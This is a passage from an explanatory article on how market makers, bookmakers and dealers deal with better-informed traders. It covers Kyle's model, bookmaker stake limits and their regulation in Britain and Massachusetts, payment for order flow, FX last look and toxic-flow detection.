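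Glosten and Milgrom give the example of a share worth either $1 or $11, where insiders know which. They find that when 30% of traders are insiders, no ask price lets the market maker break even. Under their equations, this happens, for instance, when the market maker thinks there is a 30% chance that the share is worth $11. The market maker can still buy shares, because people who want to sell are less sensitive to price in the example. Glosten and Milgrom compare the problem to the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer so little that owners of good cars withdraw.

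A closed market tends to stay closed because the market maker learns from better predictors' trades. When trading stops, it stops learning and remains at a disadvantage. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that the market reopens only if the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way.

One suggestion is that everyone could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on early trades, used what it learned from them to make later trades safer, and recovered the losses on those later trades. A competitive market maker cannot do this, because rivals would undercut it once the later trades became profitable. An exchange could instead give one firm some monopoly power and cap its spread. Some exchanges have adopted a similar arrangement, mostly for shares that trade rarely. *Market making obligations and firm value* describes contracts with "designated market makers", which most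 often set a maximum spread that obliges the market maker to offer better prices than it otherwise would.

A dealer that knows its clients can avoid charging uninformed clients for its losses to informed ones. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) describes a dealer that sorts clients into tiers and sets each tier's prices according to the usual markout on its trades. The cost of an informed client also depends on the dealer's existing position. Suppose a dealer buys €1 million of an asset at 3 basis points below the market price, which earns it €300, and the price then falls by 1 basis point. If the dealer already held €4 million, it loses €500 on the whole position and ends up €200 behind. If it was instead short €4 million, it gains €300 on the remaining €3 million short position and ends up €600 ahead.

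Barzykin and colleagues also model clients who predict prices from the dealer's quotes. A dealer that holds too much of an asset lowers both its bid and ask prices to attract buyers, and an observant client infers that the dealer is about to sell.

### How a better predictor hides its trades

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders buy or sell one unit at a time. In practice, a trader with a strong forecast wants to buy a lot. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) extends the theory to orders of different sizes and shows that size itself affects the price, because it changes what people believe the asset is worth.

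Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, asked how much a better predictor should buy when it knows that its own order will move the price. In his model, one insider knows what an asset will be worth, and noise traders place random orders. Market makers see only the total of all orders, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's. The market makers set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value, so they break even on average.

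Two quantities determine the result. The standard deviation of the asset's value around its initial price *p*₀ is σ_v, and the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order is σ_u. Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. An insider who knows that the value is *v* and buys *x* shares expects a profit of (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*. This is largest at

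*x* = (*v* − *p*₀) ÷ 2λ,

at which point the insider's own buying has closed half the gap between price and value. The market makers, who expect the insider to trade this way, work out how much a share of net buying tells them about the value. Only one λ is consistent with both sides' calculations:

λ = σ_v ÷ 2σ_u.

The insider's average profit is then ½σ_vσ_u, which is also the noise traders' average loss.

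For example, if σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 10,000 shares, each 100 shares of net buying raises the price by 1 cent. If the asset is worth $2 more than its price, the insider buys 10,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 on average and earns $10,000. If the noise traders doubled their orders, the insider could buy 20,000 shares with the same effect on the price and earn twice as much.

The insider's profit therefore depends as much on the volume of uninformed trading as on its information. The same calculation works for a trader that can only estimate the value, with σ_v replaced by the standard deviation of its estimates around the price. A forecaster that explains half of the variance in the asset's value would earn about 71% of what a perfect forecaster earns. Perfect forecasts would raise its profit by 41%, while moving to a market with twice as much uninformed trading would double it.

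All this assumes a single round of trading. Kyle also let the insider split its order into many small pieces over a day, which doubles its average profit to σ_vσ_u. Half of this profit comes from moving the price gradually to the true value, which lets the insider buy its early shares at lower prices. The other half comes from trading against the price movements that noise traders cause along the way. Price impact also doubles, to σ_v ÷ σ_u, because the market makers know that more informed buying will follow. The insider's trades are a small part of the volume at any moment, but they tend to go in the same direction. Measures that estimate informed trading from imbalances between buying and selling are designed to detect this pattern.

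Kyle's insider has no rivals, so it can trade patiently. Several traders with the same forecast would have to race one another and would keep less of the profit.

### More accurate prices

Better predictors also make prices more accurate. In Kyle's single round, half of the insider's information ends up in the price, and when trading continues all day, all of it does. The $1 contract shows how accuracy is related to the cost of trading. Suppose each better predictor has an independent estimate that is right 90% of the time. When 10% of traders are better predictors, each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by 0.54/0.46, and each sale divides them by the same amount. The market maker needs 19 more purchases than sales to become 95% sure that the event will happen. If it is going to happen, there are on average 8 more purchases than sales per 100 trades, so this takes about 240 trades.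 When half of traders are better predictors, the market maker needs only four more purchases than sales, which takes about ten trades.

In the second market, uninformed traders who arrive early pay a half-spread five times as large, but the spread also shrinks much sooner. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, when insiders are few, doubling their share doubles the spread, and the price reflects nearly all their information in a quarter of the time.

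*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* extends the model to an asset whose value keeps changing, and finds that the long-run spread does not depend on the share of informed traders. If only 1% of traders are informed, a purchase is probably uninformed. But the dealer has learned little from past orders, so its price may be far from the true value, and the rare informed purchase suggests a large error. If many traders are informed, each purchase is more likely to be informed, but the dealer's price is already close to the true value. Over time, orders must remove as much uncertainty as the asset's changing value adds, so each order carries the same amount of information in both cases, and the spread is the same. When more informed traders arrive, the spread widens temporarily, then returns to its old level, while the price stays more accurate.

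That result depends on uninformed traders who always trade, however wide the spread becomes. In a market whose customers can leave, the temporary widening might close the market before the dealer had learned enough to narrow the spread. The paper therefore supports a claim about markets with captive customers, such as hedgers, but provides much less evidence about markets whose customers bet for fun.

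Spreads are also an unreliable sign that better predictors are present. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2016), in *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*, studied activist investors, who buy shares in a company before publicly disclosing their stake. Spreads were narrower when these investors traded. Collin-Dufresne and Fos attribute this to the investors' timing, since informed traders who can choose when to trade will wait until many uninformed people are trading, which is consistent with Kyle's model.

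Some recent work suggests that informed traders can even benefit market makers. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) simulated a market where several market makers learned to set prices by trial and error. The asset's true value moved at random, and the simulation varied the share of other traders who were informed, meaning they were more likely to buy when the price was below the true value and to sell when it was above. The market makers' combined final wealth rose from −1.18 with 1% informed traders to 9.92 with 10% and 14.92 with 90%, while their spreads hardly changed.

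The gain came from shorter mispricings. Trades in the simulation tend to trigger more trades, so with few informed traders the price could drift away from the true value for a long time. Market makers accumulated large positions during the drift and lost money when the price snapped back. With 95% informed traders, the price stayed within one or two ticks (the smallest possible price changes) of the true value. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin conclude that more accurate prices can offset the losses from adverse selection and, outside the least informed markets, outweigh them. Market makers' wealth did not rise steadily with the share of informed traders. In a more volatile version, it was −7.95 with 1% informed traders, 6.76 with 10%, 2.71 with 70% and 12.82 when everyone was informed.

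*Market Making with Fads, Informed, and Uninformed Traders* (Barucci, Mathieu and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025) concludes the opposite, that a larger share of informed traders hurts the market maker. Its market maker quotes around a reference price from outside the model, so it gains nothing when informed traders correct the price. Whether a real market maker gains depends on whether it has another good source for the price. A market maker in a heavily traded share or currency usually does, but one in an obscure prediction market may not.

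The simulation also favours market makers because its informed traders keep trading, though less often, when the price is unfavourable to them, and they pay the spread when the price is already right. This helps explain how market makers could profit even when every other trader was informed. Glosten and Milgrom's model rules this out if those traders have no other motive to trade. An AI agent that traded only when its forecast beat the price would also correct mispricings, but it would not give market makers this income. The result therefore applies less well to such an agent than to informed traders who also have other reasons to trade.

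### Market makers that learn to predict their customers

A market maker can also become the better predictor. Large investors, like Kyle's insider, split their orders to limit their effect on the price, but a fast trader may detect a regular pattern in those orders and trade ahead of them. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) tested whether a market maker could learn to do this. They simulated a market in which one trader bought or sold a large quantity in equal slices at regular intervals. They let the market maker learn by trial and error and measured its results by the Sharpe ratio, average profit divided by how much the profit fluctuates.

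A market maker that had not trained against large, persistent orders had a Sharpe ratio of 129 when no such order was present. When it faced an order 1.8 times as large as all other trading, the ratio fell to −96 for a buy order and −92 for a sell order. The large trader had no information about the asset's value, but its persistent buying or selling moved the price, which made its orders toxic for the market maker.

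Jafree and colleagues then trained a market maker in a busier market and told it whether a large order was under way and in which direction. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 39.6 before a large purchase to 150.4 during it, but fell from 38.2 to −5.0 when the order was a sale. It had learned to hold more of the asset whenever a large order was present, typically six units during purchases and four during sales, compared with none otherwise. It gained when the price rose and lost when the price fell, so part of its apparent skill was a habit of buying. More training did not fix this, and the paper reports results from an earlier stage of training.

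The market maker's profit did not come at the large trader's expense. The trader's purchases cost 0.24 basis points more than the price at the start of the order, compared with 7.05 in a market without the learned market maker. For sales, the cost fell from 10.36 basis points to 2.31. But the experiment introduced the market maker and its information about the order together, so the saving may come from having another firm willing to trade. A fairer test would compare two equally trained market makers, only one of which knew about the order. The experiment also leaves out the hardest step, which is detecting the order, as a real market maker would have to do.

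## How bookmakers limit and close winning accounts

A market maker on an anonymous exchange charges everyone more because it cannot tell which customers are the better predictors. An online bookmaker has each customer's name and full betting history, so it can offer everyone the same odds and decide how much money to accept from each customer.

### From profile to closure

Bookmakers first profile a customer by checking how often they beat the closing line and looking for betting patterns that suggest a particular method. Since June 2026, bookmakers in Massachusetts have had to tell customers why their betting is limited, and the notices reveal some of these patterns. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* lists suspected coordination between bettors, attempts to exploit odds that lag behind live play, and arbitrage, which means backing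 both sides of a game with different bookmakers whose odds disagree enough to guarantee a profit.

The bookmaker then lowers the customer's *stake factor*, the share of the normal maximum bet that it will accept from that customer. If the normal maximum is £1,000, a factor of 0.01 leaves a maximum of £10. A customer with a 5% edge would earn an average of £50 from the full bet but only 50p from the reduced one. The bookmaker can apply the factor to every sport or only to some, and can lower it again. At a factor of zero the customer cannot bet, even though the account remains open. The last step is to close the account, which some bookmakers never do.

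A low stake factor discourages people partly because finding good bets takes work, and few would spend ten minutes on research to earn 50p. An AI agent might, since it would still make 40p per bet if it spent 10p on computing. But the bookmaker would still have cut its loss by 99%, so cheap research lets the agent keep betting but does not restore its profits.

Bookmakers could instead offer everyone worse odds, as market makers do when they widen their spreads. Suppose ordinary customers stake £1 million a month and lose 5% of it, while skilled customers stake £200,000 and win 5%. The bookmaker earns £50,000 from the ordinary customers and loses £10,000 to the skilled ones. To recover the £10,000 through worse odds, it would have to keep an extra 0.83% of all stakes. If more than about 17% of the ordinary customers' betting then moved to a rival, the bookmaker would earn less than if it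 had done nothing. A stake factor of 0.01 for the skilled customers cuts their winnings to £100 without changing anyone else's odds.

A ban on limits would probably lead bookmakers to offer worse odds. The consultant Dustin Gouker told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission in September 2025 that bookmakers would be likely to respond with fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*). He pointed to Illinois, where some bookmakers responded to a state tax on each bet by adding a surcharge and others by setting a minimum stake. He acknowledged that the comparison was inexact. Unlike a ban on limits, a tax falls on every bet, not just those of skilled customers.

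### Three researchers who beat the odds

In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner describe what happened to their own betting accounts. They assumed that the average odds across up to 32 bookmakers were about right and looked for a bookmaker whose odds were out of line, rather than forecasting football matches themselves.

For each possible result, they turned the average odds into a probability and subtracted 0.05 to allow for the bookmakers' margin. If the average odds were 2.00, for example, the probability was 0.50, or 0.45 after the subtraction. In that case, they bet if any bookmaker offered odds above 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.22.

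They first tested this rule on the closing odds of 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015. It selected 56,435 bets, which returned 3.5%, while bets on random results at the best available odds lost 3.3%. With odds from one to five hours before kick-off, which a bettor could more realistically have taken, the rule returned 9.9% on 6,994 bets. When they began checking bookmakers' sites by hand, they found that about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed. They still made 5.5% on 407 pretend bets, then began betting $50 at a time with real money.

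Over five months in 2016, Kaunitz and colleagues made $957.50 on 265 real bets. They report a return of 8.5%, although it is 7.2% if every stake was the full $50. Within a few months, bookmakers were holding some bets for manual inspection, refusing others and cutting stakes. William Hill would accept only about $24, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues then stopped betting, partly because the bets that bookmakers still accepted were unlikely to be a random sample of the good ones.

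The bettors' real winnings prove little by themselves. Random betting would match or beat the combined result of their pretend and real bets about one time in eleven, so the case for the method rests on the much larger historical tests. At odds of around 2.3, the standard error on 265 real bets is about 7 percentage points, so the profit was only about one standard error above zero. Each bookmaker saw only some of those bets and could hardly have identified skill from the results, which shows how early the bookmakers acted. They probably noticed that the customers kept choosing odds well above other bookmakers'.

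### How many customers bookmakers restrict

The best figures on the practice come from Britain. In early 2025 the Gambling Commission asked some of the largest online bookmakers how they had restricted accounts during 2024 for commercial reasons, rather than for reasons such as crime prevention or safer gambling. Its chief executive summarised the answers that July in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025). The request covered most of the market and 14,923,840 accounts with at least one bet during the year. Bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%.

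| Restriction | Share of active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced maximum stake | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| Betting blocked, account still open | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Barred from some markets only | 0.25% | 5.72% |

The shares of restricted accounts add up to more than 100% because some accounts faced several restrictions. Rhodes infers that bookmakers reduced the stakes on many accounts before closing them. Based on the totals, at least 14% of restricted accounts, or about a quarter of the closed ones, must have faced both measures, and the true figure could be much higher. Some companies use stake factors almost exclusively, and several reported that they do not close accounts for commercial reasons.

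The figures count accounts, not people, and one person may hold accounts with several bookmakers. This helps explain the gap in Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* between the official restriction rate of 4.31% and the 31.8% of respondents to the newspaper's survey who had faced a restriction in the past year. Someone with eight accounts, each with an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, would have a 30% chance of at least one. The chances are not actually independent, because a bettor who worries one bookmaker will probably worry others. People who answer a racing newspaper's betting survey are also likely to be keener bettors than most.

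The other main set of official figures comes from Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission found that bookmakers were limiting 0.64% of the state's accounts on 10 December 2024. This rate is not directly comparable with the British 2.68% for reduced stakes, because it covers all customers who had registered since online betting began in the state, many of whom may no longer bet, whereas the British figure covers only accounts in use that year.

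When bookmakers do limit customers, the limits are usually severe in both places.

| Maximum stake, as a share of the normal maximum | Britain | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| 1% to 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| 50% or more | 13.5% | 17.7% |

The British column adds up to more than 100% because some bookmakers counted an account twice when its factor changed or differed between markets. In the more detailed British figures, about 59% of stake factors were below 10% of the normal maximum, so a typical limited customer loses most of the profit that skill could bring.

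### Why half of restricted customers are losing

In Britain, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Together with the account totals, these percentages imply that bookmakers had restricted about 7.9% of the accounts in profit and 3.1% of those in loss. Winning accounts were therefore about two and a half times as likely to be restricted, but more than nine in ten were not. These rates are approximate because two bookmakers had trouble supplying the profit figures.

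More surprisingly, 51.29% of restricted accounts were losing money. Luck explains part of this. A customer with a 3% edge at even odds has more than a one-in-three chance of being behind after 100 bets, and a bookmaker that tracks closing-line value may recognise the edge well before then. Once it cuts the customer's stakes, they can no longer win back the early losses. The figures also cover the whole life of each account, so someone who lost £2,000 over several years and then found a profitable method would still count as a loser when the bookmaker noticed the change.

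Other restricted customers may cost the bookmaker money, or seem likely to, without having made a profit with it. An arbitrage bettor, who backs opposing outcomes at two bookmakers, profits overall but may easily be behind at either one. Bookmakers also make mistakes, and some of the customers they limit probably have no edge.

The British data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If all restricted customers had a 3% edge and had placed 100 bets, about 60% would be in profit. If bookmakers chose accounts at random, about 25% would be. The actual figure, 46.78%, is between the two, which fits a system that identifies many skilled bettors but also restricts many ordinary ones.

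The Massachusetts evidence on accuracy is more direct, because the commission compared stake factors with closing-line value instead of profit. It found that customers who beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, and those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. The commission did not publish the strength of this relationship or examine other factors that might affect a limit. If the relationship is weak, bookmakers could still be misjudging many customers.

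### Rewarding the customers who lose

Bookmakers also use profiles to identify customers worth keeping. In Massachusetts, customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, who may have a personal host and receive special offers, while very few limited customers were VIPs. In October 2026, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* described extravagant perks for people who lose large sums. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that DraftKings, one of the largest American bookmakers, gave VIP status to a ProPublica reporter who was deliberately betting like a problem gambler. Three Democrats in Congress have since demanded more information about such programmes.

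According to Tupikova (2026), in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model*, the *New York Times* found that DraftKings had a model from 2023 that estimated each online casino player's expected loss per promotion, and that it gave more bonuses to the players with the highest estimates. 方 (2026), in *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, writes that the newspaper interviewed about 40 former employees and described an internal measure called "elasticity", which predicts how a bettor will respond to a promotion. The summary adds that DraftKings denies targeting customers unfairly. A proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court makes a similar accusation, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*, but no court has ruled on it.

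The Massachusetts commission responded in September 2026 by telling its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed bookmaker uses AI (Tupikova (2026), in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Commissioner Paul Brodeur called the newspaper's findings disturbing but noted that other consumer businesses use similar technology.

This reporting mostly concerns promotions for likely losers, and there is much less public evidence that bookmakers use AI to decide which winners to limit. The commission asked bookmakers about this in April 2025 but promised to keep their answers confidential. A company that can predict how much each customer will lose can also identify likely winners, and better models would let it do so after fewer bets. A skilled AI agent may therefore face a bookmaker that uses AI to detect it.

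### What the law allows

British bookmakers are allowed to turn away winners. Rhodes notes that gambling companies have no general duty to serve the public, and may make commercial decisions as long as they do not discriminate on legally protected grounds such as race or sex. Being a successful bettor is not one of those grounds. The government's 2023 White Paper on gambling says that bookmakers should tell customers, before they deposit money, how, when and why their accounts might be restricted. The Gambling Commission has been exploring ways to improve this communication, but does not plan to dictate the limits.

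Operators have a practical argument for limiting bets as well as a legal one. A bookmaker quotes odds to millions of people on thousands of events, and some of those odds will always be wrong. If it had to accept every bet in full, customers who look for errors would bet as much as they could on those odds, and its other customers would eventually pay for the losses. Some of the bettors it limits are working together or abusing promotions, and don't forecast better than the bookmaker does.

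Kaunitz and colleagues compare the way bookmakers present their odds to "bait" advertising, in which a shop advertises goods on terms it doesn't intend to honor. They say bookmakers invite everyone to bet but expect to serve only those who lose. They want governments either to make bookmakers admit publicly that they will ban successful customers or to forbid them from discriminating against them.

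The two sides come closest to disagreeing directly about what customers know in advance. British law can treat a misleading omission as unfair if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A bettor could argue that opening an account is such a decision, and that people might not open one if they knew the bookmaker might cut their stakes to pennies if they did well. *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the British law firm Wiggin, argues that nobody has a right to bet, and that a bookmaker that has warned customers about possible restrictions does not act unfairly by imposing one without giving its reasons. This argument is strong if the warning is prominent and specific, but much weaker if it is a line in the terms and conditions that few customers read.

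Massachusetts now requires bookmakers to explain the limits they impose on customers. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the state's commission approved the rule in February 2026. Since 1 June, a bookmaker must notify a customer within 48 hours of imposing a limit, give a specific explanation, and do so again each time it lowers the limit further. It must also explain old limits that are still in place, and keep the notices for the commission to audit. The commission had considered stronger measures, including a cap on the percentage of customers that a bookmaker may limit. Another would have tied the highest stake factor to the lowest, so that a bookmaker that cut one customer to 1% of the default could not raise any customer above 199%.

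The first notices described the general type of behaviour but did not identify the bets that aroused suspicion. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", which could describe almost any attempt to find a good bet. Most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw linked the customer to a network of restricted users whose bets suggested arbitrage. Bookmakers have a reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would teach skilled bettors what to avoid. But vague notices also make it hard for an innocent customer to point out a mistake.

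Australia goes further with its minimum-bet rule, which Racing Post describes as a guarantee that customers can place a bet large enough to win a specified amount. The rules cover racing, not sport in general. If the amount were $1,000, a customer could stake $250 at decimal odds of 5.00, and a 5% edge would earn $12.50 on average. Such a rule limits how far a bookmaker can cut a winner's stakes, while still capping the bookmaker's loss on each bet.

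Casinos face a similar question over card counters, blackjack players who track the cards dealt and bet more when the remaining cards favour them. Nevada casinos may ask such players to leave. New Jersey's supreme court ruled in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982) that a casino could not exclude a player for counting cards, because only the state regulator could make such a rule. New Jersey casinos can still make counting less profitable, for example by shuffling more often, which slows the game for everyone at the table. This resembles Gouker's prediction for betting, since a business that cannot turn winners away has reason to make its product worse for everyone.

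### Second accounts and proxies

Limits work only if the customer cannot come back under another name. Rhodes worries that restrictions drive people to illegal bookmakers or to "multi-accounting", where one person bets through several accounts. Multi-accounting also makes it harder for a bookmaker to spot money laundering, match-fixing or a gambling problem, because the bookmaker does not know who is betting.

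Betting through another person, or *proxy betting*, raises similar problems. The best-known recent case involved a location restriction rather than a stake limit. The podcaster Bill Simmons lives in California, where online sports betting is illegal. In August 2026 he said on his show that he had asked his daughter's boyfriend in Massachusetts to log into his FanDuel account and place bets for him. Defector's *Now We Know How Much Money Bill Simmons Had His Daughter’s Boyfriend* (2026) reports that FanDuel voided 22 bets worth $21,800, placed over three days that month, and told the state regulator about them.

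The rules in this case also apply to someone evading a limit. InGame quotes FanDuel's terms, which reserve an account "solely for your personal use" and allow the company to suspend customers permanently and keep their winnings. Massachusetts also requires bookmakers to take commercially reasonable steps to stop people from betting as agents for others, as on360.ca notes, and in November the commission decided to hold a formal hearing on FanDuel over the bets (Tupikova (2026), in *Massachusetts Sends FanDuel to Hearing Over Simmons Proxy Bets*). The case became public because Simmons admitted to it, so it provides little evidence that bookmakers can detect proxies by themselves. But the threat of regulatory action gives them another reason to act on suspicion.

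The terms that InGame quotes prohibit access by "other individuals" but do not mention software, so they leave open whether an AI agent may bet from its owner's account. A firm that placed its agent's bets through many people's accounts would much more clearly breach the terms. If hundreds of customers independently asked the same AI model for advice, they might back the same team at the same odds within minutes of each other, and a bookmaker looking for coordinated betting could mistake them for one bettor with hundreds of accounts.

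## How dealers choose which orders to accept

Bookmakers mostly decide how much to accept from each customer, but dealers in shares and currencies can choose among individual orders. A dealer that recognises an order from an uninformed customer can fill it at a good price and leave the other orders to somebody else. Economists call this sorting *segmentation*.

### Payment for order flow

When a small investor in the US buys shares through a broker, the broker often sends the order to a *wholesaler* instead of a stock exchange. A wholesaler is a dealer that fills orders from its own account, and it may pay the broker for sending them, which is called *payment for order flow*. The wholesaler has to match or beat the best price on the exchanges. It can usually afford to, because exchange prices include a charge for adverse selection and most small investors know nothing that would cost the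 wholesaler money.

The wholesaler can choose orders without assessing each investor's skill. Battalio and Holden (2001) modelled dealers who sort orders by "externally verifiable" characteristics, which are objective facts about a trader or an order that an outsider can easily check, such as whether the customer is a professional trader. They cite a 1991 industry report confirming that firms buying order flow normally excluded orders from professionals.

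Critics call this *cream-skimming*, because the wholesaler takes the profitable orders and leaves the rest to the exchange. In the earlier example, 10 better predictors, who are right 90% of the time, and 90 uninformed traders trade a $1 contract, and the break-even half-spread is 4 cents. If a wholesaler diverts some of the uninformed traders, better predictors make up a larger share of those who remain, so the break-even half-spread rises.

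| Uninformed traders diverted | Half-spread on the exchange | Average profit of a better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 cents | 36.0 cents |
| 45 of 90 | 7.3 | 32.7 |
| 72 of 90 | 14.3 | 25.7 |
| All 90 | 40.0 | 0 |

There is good evidence that dealers sort orders this way. Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, studied shares that traded both in New York and on the Cincinnati Stock Exchange, where dealers paid brokers for orders. They found a significant difference in how much information the orders carried in the two places, consistent with cream-skimming.

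The evidence that sorting harms the exchange's remaining customers is more mixed. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov and colleagues) cites a study by Degryse, de Jong and van Kervel, which found that each trade on the public exchanges moves the price further when more trading takes place on venues that don't display their orders. But Battalio (1997), in *Third Market Broker-Dealers*, found that spreads did not widen after one large dealer began buying orders in New York-listed shares. Either the dealer left too little adverse selection on the exchange to matter, or its competition made up for the harm.

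Wholesalers often beat the exchange's price by a fraction of a cent, so regularly that researchers use the odd fractions to pick out small investors' trades in public data. Defenders of the practice cite these better prices, but small investors may still pay more than they would without sorting if it has widened the exchange's spread. In the example with 45 traders diverted, a wholesaler that beats the exchange by 1 cent charges a half-spread of 6.3 cents, whereas everybody paid 4 cents before. Small investors come out ahead there only if the wholesaler beats the exchange by more than 3.3 cents. Wholesalers might do so if they competed hard enough, since these orders carry little adverse selection. The cost would then fall on uninformed traders whom nobody can recognise, such as a pension fund that trades through professionals.

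How much of the benefit reaches the investor varies widely between brokers. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, placed about 85,000 simultaneous orders through six brokerage accounts. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across the accounts. Wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade, and the payments the brokers received did not explain the gaps. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2020 that the broker Robinhood had accepted unusually high payments at the expense of its customers, who got worse prices and lost $34.1 million even after counting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

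### Last look

Currency dealers stream prices to many clients at once, and many dealers keep the right to reject a client's request to trade at the quoted price. This right is called *last look*, and its rules come mainly from the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a forum of central banks and private firms. GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) describes the process. When a client asks to trade, the dealer checks that the details are right and that the client has enough credit. The dealer also compares the quoted price with its own estimate of the current price, and rejects the request if the gap exceeds a set tolerance.

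A *symmetric* check rejects an order after a large price change in either direction, while an *asymmetric* one rejects it only if a large change would cost the dealer money. Suppose a client asks to buy euros and the dealer tolerates a change of 1 pip (0.0001 dollars per euro). Both checks reject the order if the price rises by 2 pips before the dealer decides, but only the symmetric one rejects it if the price falls by 2 pips.

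| Price since the quote | Symmetric check | Asymmetric check |
|---|---|---|
| Up 2 pips | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unchanged | Accepts | Accepts |
| Down 2 pips | Rejects | Accepts |

Suppose the price rises a quarter of the time, falls a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same, and a client with no forecast always tries again after a rejection. Under the symmetric check, she pays the current price every time. Under the asymmetric check, she pays 2 pips too much whenever the price has fallen, which costs her an average of half a pip per request. Some dealers avoid this by filling the order at the new, lower price.

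Dealers defend last look mainly by arguing that without it they could have to sell far more than they intended. A dealer willing to sell €5 million might show that offer to 20 clients, and if all of them accepted at once, it would have to sell €100 million. An offer on a central exchange cannot trade for more than its stated size. A client's request to trade can also arrive well after the dealer sent the quote. According to BloombergQuint's *Citadel, Vanguard Call for End to Controversial FX Last Look* (2017), supporters also say that last look lets dealers quote on more platforms and protects them against faster, more sophisticated traders.

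Opponents of last look object that the dealer gets a free choice while the client bears the risk. A rejected client loses the quote, may have to trade at a worse price, and has shown the dealer what trade she wants to make. Andy Maack, who ran currency trading at the fund manager Vanguard, told BloombergQuint that more disclosure would not be enough. The bank Barclays called it a conflict of interest for a dealer to trade on a client's request while still deciding whether to accept it. The Full FX's *What is the FX Market Going to Do About Last Look?* picks out the underlying question from a paper by the trading firm XTX, which is whether dealers should use last look for commercial purposes at all.

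The industry's answer is GFXC's *FX Global Code*, a voluntary set of principles. The first version, in May 2017, described trading on the client's request during the last-look window as "likely inconsistent with good market practice", and GFXC (2017) reported considerable debate over it. That December the committee changed the wording to say that dealers should not do it. The one exception is for a dealer that has agreed in advance to buy what the client wants and pass on the full amount. Under the code, dealers should also explain how they use last look, and should not use it to gather information from requests they do not intend to accept.

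The most important change for a better predictor was to *hold times*, which some dealers added after the checks to see how the market moved following the client's request. A hold time gives the dealer a very short markout before it commits, so it can reject a trade that has already started to move against it. In 2021 GFXC said that any delay beyond what the checks need is contrary to the code. FX Markets' *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look* reported that some in the market called this a "game changer". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took the same view, and FX Markets' *FCA move brings regulatory risk to use of hold times* reported that individuals at firms that kept hold times could face investigation. Risk.net's *Morgan Stanley and UBS remove FX hold times, new disclosures reveal* found that those two banks had dropped theirs and Goldman Sachs had none, but NatWest Markets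 was keeping its hold time.

These rules still apply. GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) lists changes to five of the code's 55 principles, but not to the one on last look. Public registers held 1,549 statements of commitment to the code by June 2026 (GFXC, 2026).

Without a hold time, last look mainly protects dealers from clients who trade on an outdated quote. A client whose forecast takes an hour to come true will usually pass the price check, because the price has not moved yet. The dealer cannot use last look to reject her trade, but it can study her record afterwards and offer her worse prices.

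### Scoring each order

A currency broker can also fill every order and then decide whether to keep the risk. If a client buys euros, the broker may *internalise* the trade by holding the opposite position itself, or *externalise* it by immediately buying the same amount on an exchange. The method in Cartea and colleagues' *Detecting Toxic Flow* chooses between the two by estimating the chance that each trade will become toxic, meaning that the client could close it at a profit within a set time.

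The estimate uses 183 inputs. Eight statistics about the recent market, such as volatility, the spread, and the balance between the amounts on offer to buy and to sell, supply 168 of them. The broker calculates each statistic over seven look-back periods measured in seconds, seven in number of trades and seven in volume traded. The other 15 inputs include the size of the order, the client's current position, and the share of the client's past trades that turned out toxic. A neural network turns the inputs into a probability, and the broker updates the network each time the outcome of a trade becomes known. Each update and prediction takes less than a millisecond.

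The decision rule follows from comparing the income with the expected loss. If the broker earns a half-spread of *h* on the trade, and a toxic trade moves the price against it by η, it should keep the trade when the probability of toxicity is below

cutoff = *h* ÷ η.

With a half-spread of $10 per million euros and a price move of $40, the broker keeps trades with less than a 25% chance of being toxic. A broker that dislikes large positions adjusts this cutoff based on what it already holds. If it owns a lot of euros, for example, it will accept a client purchase that is more likely to be toxic, because selling euros reduces its position.

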